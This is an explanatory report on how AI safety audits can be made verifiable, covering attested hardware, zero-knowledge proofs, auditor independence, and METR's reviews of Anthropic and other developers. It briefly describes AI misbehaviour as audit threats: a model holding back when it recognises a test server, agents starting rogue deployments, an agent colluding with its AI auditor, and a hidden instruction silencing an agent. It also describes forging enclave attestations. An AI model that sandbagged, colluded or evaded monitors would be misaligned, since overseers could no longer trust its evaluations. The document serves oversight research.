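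Secret deletions are easier to catch if the computer running the test signs each record as it makes it. The computer also adds the record's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the record, to a log that can only grow. From time to time, an outside witness stores a single hash that summarises the whole log. If the auditor later deletes the record of the model's success on task 37, the remaining records will no longer match the witness's hash. Web browsers rely on a similar system to catch wrongly issued website certificates.

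Signing and hashing take very little computing compared with running a large model, but they don't stop false records from entering the log. Whoever controls the computer can invent a failed attempt, sign it and add it, and every later check will succeed. A reader who relies on a witnessed log must still trust that party to have recorded what really happened.

### The 100 tasks inside attested hardware

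Attestation is meant to detect invented records. Some processors can run a program in an enclave, an isolated environment with encrypted memory that even the computer's owner should be unable to read or change. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip, which the chip uses to sign a hash of the software in the enclave. Outsiders can check the signature against the manufacturer's certificates.

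Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, used enclaves to test a commercial model without showing the model to the evaluator or the questions to the developer. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a way to publish the result so that outsiders can check it. Together, the two methods would turn the 100-task test into the following procedure:

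1. The developer prepares the model and the software that runs it. The auditor prepares the tasks and the scoring program.
2. One of them rents a machine with an enclave. This gives that party the power to switch the machine off, but no other advantage.
3. Each party asks the enclave for its signed hash and sends a fresh random number with the request, so that nobody can pass off an old answer as a new one. Each compares the hash with that of the software it expects.
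4. The developer uploads the model and the auditor uploads the tasks, both encrypted so that only the enclave can open them.
5. Each party reviews the other's code. They may black out trade secrets if a checking tool confirms that the hidden parts use only approved functions, none of which can send data out.
6. Once both parties approve, the enclave runs the tasks and counts the successes.
7. The enclave signs a statement that links the hashes of the model, the tasks and the scoring program to the result of 14. The statement goes into a public log.

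The regulator can check this statement without trusting the auditor about any part of the run. The auditor cannot change the count, and the developer cannot train the model on the tasks because it cannot read them. When the auditor retires the tasks, it can publish them, and anyone can then confirm that they match the hash.

The practice servers would have to run in the enclave too. Otherwise, someone could tamper with the server log that shows whether the model succeeded. The regulator would also need to know that the model with this hash is the one the developer releases. Schnabl and colleagues propose running the released model in an enclave as well, so that every reply comes with evidence that the audited model produced it.

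In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced the first such test of a commercial model (Isaac, Messing and Lum, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, 2026). AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with prompts that no model had processed before, on subjects such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then tested the same model for harmful content specific to Singapore. A 2024 rehearsal by Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute had used only five rows of public data and GPT-2, an old public model.

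Attestation now adds little computing overhead. Schnabl and colleagues' prototype ran a model with 8 billion parameters on ordinary processors at less than two tokens per second. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $0.12 on a graphics processor (GPU) outside an enclave. A year later, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measured a slowdown of only about 1.5% to 3% for a 229-billion-parameter model on four or eight GPUs with enclave support. With badly configured software, the slowdown was 30% to 40%. The paper did not measure models spread over several machines, as the largest models must be. Trask and colleagues found that the main obstacle was the time people spent on legal agreements and code review.

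### What attested hardware leaves to trust

Normally, the cloud company and the chip maker would have to collude to defeat an enclave. But in the Gemini pilot, Google owned the model and ran both the cloud service and the service that signed and verified the attestation. Some of the software that ran Gemini was proprietary, so AVERI could not inspect all of it. AVERI knew this and accepted it. Its staff then graded the model's answers outside the enclave, so a reader must still trust their grading. Trask and colleagues, who include employees of Google and AVERI, disclose all of this and plan to fix some of it.

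An enclave is also less secure against someone with physical access to the machine. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) used such access and equipment costing less than $1,000 to forge attestations for current server chips. Intel and AMD consider these attacks outside what their chips are designed to prevent. A developer that ran an audit in its own data centre would have that access.

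Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on several manufacturers' hardware, so that readers can choose which attestation to believe. This makes a forged result more likely to be noticed, but it also makes the model and the tasks less secure, because a single broken enclave could leak either.

### Proofs that need no special hardware

With a zero-knowledge proof, the reader doesn't have to trust a chip maker. The developer first publishes a cryptographic commitment, which ties it to one set of model weights (the numbers that determine the model's behaviour) without revealing them. It then runs the model and computes a proof that those weights produced the stated outputs from the stated prompts. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights. South and colleagues used such proofs to show that a model with hidden weights had achieved a stated score on a public test.

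Such proofs used to be far too slow for large models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that an earlier system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to prove one run of a 7-billion-parameter model. Solberg's system, Sable, proves a 4,096-token exchange with a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, for about 6.4 cents. This still takes more than 40 times as long as running the model. Sable's proofs are also not zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would reveal a closed model's weights.

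Anthropic's FlashProve hides the weights. Solberg reports that it handles a 400-billion-parameter model at about 111 tokens per second on one GPU. At that speed, proving the whole test would take about 50 hours if each of the 100 hacking tasks used 200,000 tokens. However, FlashProve works on stretches of 1,024 tokens, and a model breaking into a server has to take account of everything it has already tried. Sable can cover 16,384 tokens, which is still much less than a long attack. A further design, *FlashProve-Next* (2026), also needs a lot of storage, at about 32 bytes per parameter, or 32 terabytes for a trillion-parameter model.

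The proofs apply to a version of the model that does all its arithmetic in whole numbers, because every rounding step has to be exact. Sable's version of one model chose the same next token as the original in 86.3% of positions. A developer that proved a score for the whole-number version and released the original would be releasing a slightly different model from the one the proof covers.

The reader must trust the mathematics behind the proof and the software that checks it. Anthropic has machine-checked proofs that FlashProve's protocol is sound, but has only tested the programs that implement it. In a hacking test, the proof covers what the model wrote but not how the practice server responded. The developer has to see the tasks to compute the proof, so it could train a later model on them. FlashProve also accepts a reply that was cut short as valid, so a developer could lower the score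 by ending the model's attempts early.

### How nuclear inspectors handle distrust

Arms-control researchers have worked on a similar problem for decades. An inspector needs to confirm that an object due to be dismantled is a real nuclear warhead, but detailed measurements would reveal its design. The host country would not let the inspector bring a detector that might record secrets, but the inspector would not trust one the host had built.

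Britain and Norway, which in 2007 began joint exercises on verifying the dismantlement of nuclear warheads, designed a radiation detector together. Its "information barrier" hides the measurements and shows only a green or red light. To guard against tampering, the two sides can build several identical units and let the inspector choose at random which to use and which to take apart. If the host has rigged one of ten units, and the inspector uses one and dismantles five, the rigged unit has a 10% chance of being used and a 50% chance of being found.

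In 2014, Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a physical version of a zero-knowledge proof, which would let an inspector check that a nuclear warhead is real without learning its design. The inspector compares the warhead with a reference warhead chosen at random from a deployed missile. Before the measurement, the host loads two sets of neutron detectors with the opposite of the pattern that a real warhead produces, so a real warhead cancels the pattern and leaves a uniform reading. The inspector decides at random which detectors to use on which warhead, so a host with a fake would escape notice only half the time, and only about 3% of the time over five rounds.

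An AI regulator could borrow random selection and joint control from warhead inspection. It could pick the test machine from the cloud company's ordinary stock and keep it in a room that neither party can enter alone, which would make a physical attack much harder. After the model's release, but not before, it could also take the model's hash from a randomly chosen server already answering customers, much as the inspector takes the reference warhead from a deployed missile.

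Taking chips apart would be less useful, because nobody can inspect a modern AI processor thoroughly enough to understand it completely. Arms-control researchers prefer simple electronics that both sides can fully understand, and one group built a detector around the processor used in the Apple II, a home computer from the 1970s. Warhead inspectors also have an easier task because they can compare an object with a known warhead, whereas there is no reference model that every safe model resembles.

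### Authentic evidence of the wrong thing

Evidence can be authentic and still mislead. Ghanem and Al-Bander distinguish a record's integrity, which depends on who could have altered it, from its coverage, which is what the record is about. They describe a company that stores hashes of public web pages and graded its own records on their scale. It had to exclude 82 addresses because it might have read only part of the page. In 74 of these cases, it had received exactly 8,388,608 bytes, the most its software would read. A hash of part of a page is genuine, but signing it, having it witnessed, or producing it in an enclave would not make it evidence about the rest of the page.

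An attested score of 14 has the same limitation. Every signature would be valid even if the enclave had stopped each attempt after ten minutes, while the model was still making progress, or if the model had recognised the practice server and held back. The signatures would also be valid if the developer released a different model. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) points out that adversarial tests cannot show whether the model a company serves is the version its customers expect.

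Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want every important record to come with a statement of its scope that gives the population the record was drawn from, what the auditor excluded and why, and whether the observation finished. For the 100 tasks, a reader would learn how many attempts ran out of time and which tasks the auditor left out. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports omit important context, including the auditors' backgrounds and conflicts of interest.

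A scope statement would reveal a shortened run, but it would not show whether the tasks resembled real attacks, which is still a judgement made in designing the test. Ghanem and Al-Bander warn that a high grade on a badly designed audit yields only "well-attested irrelevance".

### Grading the whole audit

Ghanem and Al-Bander grade the evidence, who controls the auditor, and how much technology the auditor shares with the audited system. They developed the scale for AI agents, which use tools and act with little supervision, but it applies equally when an AI agent is the auditor.

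| Grade | Who controls the auditor | Shared technology | Who could alter the evidence unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system or its operators review themselves | The same model family, tools and hosting | The audited system |
| 1 | Another team in the same organisation | A different model version, with some shared tools, safeguards or hosting | The company that runs or hosts the system |
| 2 | A separate firm that the audited organisation pays | A different model family, supplier and tools | Someone who invents a record before logging it |
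| 3 | A third party, such as a regulator, appoints and pays the auditor, which has enforceable access | No shared AI components, and a separate source of data | Someone who breaks the attested hardware |

An auditor that will not disclose its technology can get a grade of at most 1 for that part. The audit's overall grade is the lowest of its three part grades. Ghanem and Al-Bander argue for using the lowest grade because someone who wants an undeserved pass needs only one weakness. An auditor under the developer's influence can approve anything, and false records will mislead even an incorruptible one.

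If the developer paid the auditor of the 100 tasks, the audit would get 2 for control. It could get 3 for technology if a simple program counted successes from the practice server's log, and 3 for evidence if everything ran in an enclave, so its overall grade would be 2. If instead an AI grader from the developer's own model family scored the tasks on the developer's systems, the overall grade would fall to 0.

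### Auditors with the same blind spots

An AI auditor built on the same model as the system it audits may miss the same faults. Ghanem and Al-Bander analyse this risk with a method engineers use for backup equipment. Two pumps protect a reactor less well than expected if one flood can disable both, so engineers estimate what share of failures has a common cause.

Suppose the audited system and an AI auditor each miss 10% of faults. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss only 1%. If 90% of their misses have a common cause, both will miss about 9%, so the auditor will catch only about one in ten of the faults the system missed. With k reviewers, counting the system itself, the chance that all of them miss a fault is

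γ + (1 − γ)qᵏ

where γ is the chance that a common cause makes everyone miss it, here 0.09, and q is the chance that each reviewer misses it for some other reason, here about 0.011. Extra reviewers shrink the second term, but the total never falls below 9%.

Changing suppliers helps only to a limited extent, because models from different families tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine AI models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were logically related, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. On the main set of 1,000 pairs, all nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas the expected number for independent judges was less than one. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. Under the standard formula, n judges with error correlation ρ provide n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent votes,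 so the nine models provided 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would provide fewer than 2.6. The nine models' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time.

Ghanem and Al-Bander estimate from the rounded figure of two votes that up to 46% of misses by AI models from different suppliers have a common cause. An engineering standard expects between 0.5% and 5% for electronic systems that differ in design. But the estimate is based on sentence puzzles rather than audits. Taiko Toeda, who replicated their calculations, pointed out that errors can also be correlated just because some faults are hard for every reviewer to find. In that case, adding reviewers would still help. Nine reviewers would all miss about 0.9% of faults, compared with 4.6% if the correlation came entirely from common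 causes. Distinguishing the two explanations would require tests with at least three reviewers, and nobody has measured either effect in AI safety audits.

### An internal team compared with an outside firm

Ghanem and Al-Bander used their model to compare different kinds of audit. Their example is an AI agent that checks a company's invoices, and they consider four faults:

- A hidden instruction in a supplier's note stops the agent from reporting a problem.
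- The agent overlooks a duplicate invoice that names a different payee.
- An employee rewrites the agent's log.
- The agent secretly cooperates with an AI auditor.

For each fault the agent missed, they multiplied the chance that the auditor would catch it by the chance that the auditor would report it. If the fault left no reliable trace in the evidence, they counted it as missed.

| Audit | Grades for control, technology and evidence | Overall grade | Average share of missed faults surfaced | Share for the worst fault |
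|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team, same model family, company logs | 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 3.0% | 0% |
| Outside firm, same model family, witnessed records | 2, 0, 2 | 0 | 29.2% | 8.9% |
| Internal team, separate technology, attested evidence | 1, 3, 3 | 1 | 55.8% | 51.6% |
| Regulator's auditor, separate technology, company logs | 3, 3, 1 | 1 | 46.5% | 0% |
| Suggested minimum for high-risk systems | 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 56.9% | 45.8% |
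| Regulator's auditor, separate technology, attested evidence | 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 93.0% | 85.9% |

An internal team with separate technology and attested evidence finds almost twice as many faults on average as an outside firm that uses the audited system's own model family. But the lowest-grade rule gives them overall grades of 1 and 0, both below the suggested minimum for high-risk systems. The internal team also does better on its worst fault than an audit that just meets that minimum. A regulator using only the overall grade would therefore reject the internal team's audit and accept a weaker one. It would also treat the internal team's audit as equal to one by the regulator's own auditor working from company logs, who would never notice a rewritten log.

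Averaging the three grades would be worse than using the lowest one. The average overstated how well an audit would handle its worst fault in 92% of the 64 possible combinations, compared with 27% for the lowest grade. Ghanem and Al-Bander recommend publishing all three grades and treating the overall grade as a summary.

These percentages depend on inputs that Ghanem and Al-Bander chose rather than measured, including a 60% chance that an internal team reports a fault it has caught and a 90% chance for an outside firm that the audited company pays. The 90% figure looks too high, since the auditors whom plants hired in Gujarat reported only about a third of illegal readings as illegal. At that rate, the outside firm's average would fall from 29.2% to about 11%. The internal team, which leads in the table, would fall below the outside firm's 29.2% average if it reported less than about 31%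 of the faults it caught.

How likely an auditor is to report a problem it has found depends largely on its independence, which the regulator cannot observe. For the 100-task test, the parties could keep the auditor from withholding the result by having the enclave send it, signed, straight to the public log. This would not work for a review of a developer's whole safety argument, because the auditor might notice a flaw and decide not to mention it.

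## What do developers and their auditors agree on?

Whether an auditor mentions a flaw it has found depends partly on what its agreement with the developer allows it to publish. These agreements are usually confidential, but METR has described the main terms of several of its own, which have changed a good deal in a few years. METR did its early tests of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude under non-disclosure agreements that gave it no right to tell outsiders what it found. Some later agreements required it to submit certain reports for the developer's approval. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team began to get access similar to an employee's in October 2026, and that METR will publish the results of its risk assessments.

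Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices on the company's equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), and Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026) that Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their risk analysis. Anthropic therefore cannot stop METR from publishing a conclusion, but it can remove some of the evidence for it.

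### A pilot with four developers

In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study the AI agents they used internally. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR considered whether those agents could have started a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could have started a small one, but could not have made it highly robust against security measures.

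METR designed the process. Each developer gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning, and answered questions about how it used and monitored them. METR then wrote each developer a private report, and the developer decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose. The developers saw a draft of the public report a week before it came out but had no right to approve it.

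Each of the four companies had the right to withdraw before approving any of its information, and the public would not have known if one did. A company that disliked its private report could therefore have kept itself out of the public one. METR also mentioned redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions, which it calls a subjective judgement.

METR acknowledges that it accepted these terms because it depends on good working relationships with the companies, and that this affected the design of the pilot and smaller decisions along the way. It set "a relatively high bar" for objecting to redactions, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, although a regulator or a customer choosing between them would have found comparisons useful.

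METR stands by its conclusions but admits that relationships influenced the report, an admission few auditors in any industry make. Readers still can't tell which passages were affected. Someone who compared the four private reports with the public one might find out, but nothing METR has published about the pilot gives outsiders the right to make that comparison.

### How fast is AI speeding up Anthropic's research?

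METR's next large project had better terms. Anthropic invited METR to study whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any acceleration came from AI doing part of the research. This matters for safety because if models help build their successors, outsiders may have less and less time to react. METR published the results on November 5, 2026, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

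METR's work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic's staff. It took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse data.

METR saw far more than an outside tester usually does. Anthropic showed it benchmark scores for unreleased models, measurements from several stages of training, figures on computing power and headcount, the company's own estimates of how much AI was helping, and forecasts for a future model. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that the access exceeded METR's expectations and that METR alone controlled its methods and conclusions. But Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR did not request or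 receive access to use the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's records of their performance.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. It also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Anthropic's researchers had no agreed view on AI's share.

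### The evidence behind the redactions

Under the agreement, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted material. At the top of the report, METR explains that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing the redacted information. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

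Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This reason is plausible, and people worried about a race between developers might share it. It also suits Anthropic commercially. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR reported Anthropic's reason without endorsing it, and wrote that readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

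Readers can still check part of the argument. METR's main published measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Since October 2025, the scores have risen at about 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval accounts only for uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed other assumptions, such as how task difficulty is distributed, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most alternatives fitted the data about equally well. When it included models from every developer, its estimate was 1.4.

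Publishing these alternatives makes it harder for an auditor to conceal bias in its choice of main estimate. METR could have led with 1.4 to reassure the public or 2.9 to alarm it. Readers who see the whole range can tell that 1.9 was one choice among several and can ask METR to defend it.

Outsiders cannot test the most important points on the graph. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that someone looking only at public models could argue for a single jump, with no lasting change in the rate of progress. The scores of unreleased models make that argument hard to maintain, but those scores come from Anthropic. If the company later releases some of these models, outsiders can test them and check the scores. They may never see the training measurements, or the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which Anthropic also redacted.

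A METR researcher argued that evaluators should publish their evidence six weeks before METR published a conclusion that rested mainly on evidence it could not show. Writing in a personal capacity, Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outside scientists will generally have to trust that evaluators are not simply lying, but shouldn't have to trust their judgement on hard scientific questions. Cotra argues that if evaluators publish their evidence and methods, others can see which of them are competent, and developers will find it harder to get away with hiring friendly ones. Cotra allows that redactions will sometimes prevent this.

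### A number just below two

On the same day, METR also published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). In its risk reports, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR could read both the public version and a private version of the August 2026 report.

In the public version, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". According to Brinsa, the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was slightly below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but Anthropic also considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR analyzed the private data itself and found that one leading indicator was 1.97. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

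Both descriptions of 1.97 are accurate, so nobody could have caught the problem by checking the public statement against that number. METR noticed because it could compare the two versions, and its agreement allowed it to tell the public what it found. METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the early-warning threshold in the company's own safety policy.

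This is the best result so far from giving an auditor access to a developer's confidential documents. It also shows how much depends on the auditor. A more lenient auditor could have read the same private report and approved the wording because 1.97 is less than two, and readers would have had no way to know that the wording was open to dispute.

### Criticism from an auditor that needs access

In an earlier review, METR (2026) found that the evidence in the corresponding section of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support the conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model, which METR thought had too few respondents and poorly framed questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have rejected the claim that the risk was very low, but it accepted the claim because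 of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

An auditor that only wanted to please Anthropic would probably not have written these reviews. Adverse findings remain largely credible even when a reader suspects the auditor of favouring the developer, so readers can take METR's specific criticisms seriously. Anthropic also gave METR more access after the February review than before, which is some evidence that such criticism does not make Anthropic withdraw access.

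METR's record is less clear about more damaging criticism. In both reviews, METR faulted the argument or the wording but agreed that the risk from the models was low, so Anthropic could accept the criticism without withdrawing a product. The published reviews do not include a finding that a model was too dangerous to release, which would be a harder test of METR's independence and of Anthropic's tolerance. An auditor can also have a reason to criticise minor faults, because this makes its approval of everything else more convincing. There is no sign that METR has done this deliberately, but the reviews alone are not enough to rule it out.

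The finding that research had accelerated may also have suited both Anthropic and METR. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the industry to slow down while METR was doing its work. Evidence of rapid acceleration supports that call. Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, and some investors might be pleased to learn that its models were improving twice as fast. The result also fits METR's worries about losing control of AI, although Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that the finding came from wishful thinking.

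METR doesn't need Anthropic's money. It raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates*. But it needed Anthropic's data for the assessment, and the two organisations often work together. METR published at least eight reviews, tests and assessments of Anthropic's models or practices between October 2025 and November 2026. Accountants would see a familiarity threat in such a long series, even with no fee.

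Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw under the rules for accountants. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but Gyges objects that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it.

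The last objection seems the strongest, because Anthropic can certainly end the access, whereas social ties might not influence a particular judgement. Anthropic itself says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial part of this test reasonably well, but a team that works in Anthropic's offices, on Anthropic's equipment, with access that Anthropic can withdraw, does not seem to meet the operational part.

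### Which terms could expose a biased auditor?

METR's agreements are easier to examine than most. SecureBio also publishes its general terms, which do not let developers remove unfavourable findings. The UK AI Security Institute is a government body, so it does not need developers' fees or donations, but it relies on developers to grant access voluntarily and so still has a reason to stay on good terms with them. It does not appear to have published the terms on which developers let it test their models, so the public cannot tell what a company may redact or delay.

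Suppose that each of these auditors was biased in the developer's favour. The table gives the published term most likely to reveal it.

| Arrangement | Term most likely to expose the bias | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| METR's pilot with four developers | METR's notes on redactions that affected its conclusions | Unflattering claims that METR chose to leave out |
| METR's acceleration assessment | The table of missing evidence, with METR's alternative estimates | A slanted reading of the redacted evidence |
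| METR's review of the February risk report | Publication of the original review beside the updated one | Criticism METR dropped before the original |
| METR's review of the August risk report | METR's right to disclose that a finding relied on redacted evidence | Leniency about the private version |
| SecureBio's general terms | The statement on whether redactions affect its conclusions | A poor effort at the tests, or a misleading statement |
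| UK AI Security Institute | None that the public can see | Any bias |

Most of these terms depend on the auditor's own account of what is missing. They protect well against a developer that wants to distort an honest auditor's report, since the auditor can warn readers, but much less well against a biased auditor, which could describe an important redaction as minor. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* illustrates another limit. METR marked where its conclusions drew on non-public evidence, but did not review whether Anthropic had been right to leave that evidence out of its report. In its earlier *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR did consider the redactions and judged them justified on balance. It acknowledged then that its practices would not withstand a developer trying to game the review.

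A developer has reason to object to an audit that is too harsh, but not to one that is too lenient. McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Anthropic's agreement is some evidence that METR was not biased against it, because people at Anthropic who knew the redacted data could have objected if METR had exaggerated the company's acceleration. It is almost no evidence that METR was not biased in Anthropic's favour, because the same people would have had no reason to complain about a lenient result.

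The February review comes closest to passing the test. METR published its review of the report as first received, then the version it wrote after Anthropic proposed changes, with an appendix listing the differences. Readers can see whether the criticism became milder and whether Anthropic did anything to justify that. This takes little work and reveals no secrets beyond those already in the two documents.

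Secrecy about the relationship between auditor and developer makes an auditor's independence harder to verify. METR (2026) describes an internal policy with six levels of confidentiality, which covers its funding and its relationships with developers as well as technical secrets. At the strictest levels, only the researchers directly involved know which developer they are working with, and they use a code name. This protects unreleased models, but it also means outsiders may not learn of an engagement that ended without a report. METR does promise to disclose in its assessments any conflict of interest it could not mitigate.

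A second auditor with the same access would be a much better check. It could read the redacted evidence and report only whether METR's conclusions were reasonable, without revealing the evidence to Anthropic's competitors. The published terms don't provide for a second auditor. Mowshowitz supports the blunter solution of having the US Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full report. That would need legal powers that no agreement between an auditor and a developer can create.

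### Four levels of assurance

The proposal by Brundage and colleagues in *Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, would make it easier to compare such arrangements. It defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), according to how much confidence an audit can justify:

1. At AAL-1, auditors examine a particular system for a limited time. They see some non-public information but still rely heavily on what the company tells them.
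2. At AAL-2, they see more, take less on trust and look at the company as a whole.
3. At AAL-3, they have deeper access again, and can give a correspondingly higher level of assurance.
4. At AAL-4, they verify the company's claims continuously, using methods meant to work even if the company is trying to deceive them.

Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a baseline for developers of advanced AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading ones. The top two levels would require methods that auditors don't yet have.

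METR's acceleration assessment of Anthropic seems to fall between the first two of these levels, although METR did not set out to certify the company at any of them. The assessment covered the whole company and used a lot of confidential data, as an AAL-2 audit would. However, Anthropic could refuse requests, and METR took the scores of unreleased models from the company's records.

The levels mainly measure how hard it would be for a developer to deceive its auditor, and much less how hard it would be for the auditor to mislead the public. A biased auditor working at AAL-4 would have excellent evidence but could still publish a conclusion that the evidence did not support. Brundage and colleagues address this through separate safeguards on fees, shareholdings and affiliations, and through a board to oversee the auditors. The safeguards concern ties that might cause bias, while only the board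 could examine an audit to find out whether bias had affected it.

They also propose that a company reading the draft before publication be allowed to correct factual errors but not to influence the auditor's conclusions. This distinction is sensible, and METR followed something close to it in the pilot, making minor edits for accuracy and adding information after the companies commented.

The distinction can fail when a company's factual correction changes the auditor's conclusion. Suppose a draft states that AI has roughly doubled the speed of research, and the company replies that the figure is 1.97, which is less than two. The comment is factually correct, but if the auditor then changes "roughly doubled" to "less than doubled", the company has influenced the conclusion without breaking the rule. A friendly auditor might accept several such corrections and sincerely believe that they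 only made the report more accurate. Readers could detect this only if the rule also required the auditor to publish the draft and the company's comments. METR came close to doing so when it published both versions of its February review.

### The industry's account

Brundage and colleagues want rigorous verification that outsiders can compare across companies. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' association, instead stresses that an assessment should fit its purpose, and it gives the developer a large part in deciding what that purpose is. Under this approach, a developer might bring in specialists to test for one danger it knows little about, or ask a second team to confirm a surprising result, and neither job would require access to the whole company.

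There are good reasons to let an audit's purpose determine how much access the auditor gets. An outsider who only needs to run 100 hacking tasks doesn't need the developer's training data, and each additional person with access increases the risk that secrets will leak. The developer also knows its own system best. Even METR's broad assessment depended on Anthropic's researchers to explain what the internal measurements meant.

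An audit with a narrow purpose set by the developer has the same weakness as agreed-upon procedures, and it also makes a biased auditor harder to notice. An auditor who suspects that the prompt is poor can treat the matter as outside its job, and readers will not see the leniency. A contract term requiring auditors to list the questions they wanted to ask and those the developer refused would reveal some of this leniency, but only if the auditors had wanted to ask.

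Repeatable tests would help with the others. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, who leads policy at Hugging Face, said of the METR team at Anthropic that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. A narrow assessment in the Forum's style is easier to repeat than METR's eleven weeks of interviews and internal data, so a second team could more easily catch a badly done audit. But the agreement would have to give the second team access to the same model, and the developer would have to accept a checker it had not chosen.

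## What do governments and standards bodies require of AI auditors?

A law could make a developer accept a checker it had not chosen, but the best-known American commitment on AI audits is voluntary and leaves the choice to the developer. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is the administration's term for AI. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces most of the text, which commits each company to four layers of controls and audits:

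1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and ensures that they do not hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
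4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these teams and auditors.

The auditor in the third layer checks whether the developer's controls are operating as intended, and does not have to decide whether a model is safe. If the developer intended to run the 100 hacking tasks once each before a release and did so, that control is operating as intended, even if ten attempts per task would have put the model far over the limit. The wording also gives the auditor a lot of discretion to judge what the developer intended and how many lapses are tolerable. The reports go to the board committee, and the accord does not require anyone to publish them.

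The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, as Mascellino (2026) points out in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, though Trump called it "morally binding". The signatories acknowledge only that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start".

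The accord set no dates, but the White House announced some on December 3 after its AI task force met the companies. According to Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by December 31, 2026. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and it will "aim" to have its board committee meet. None of the dates applies to the auditors' work.

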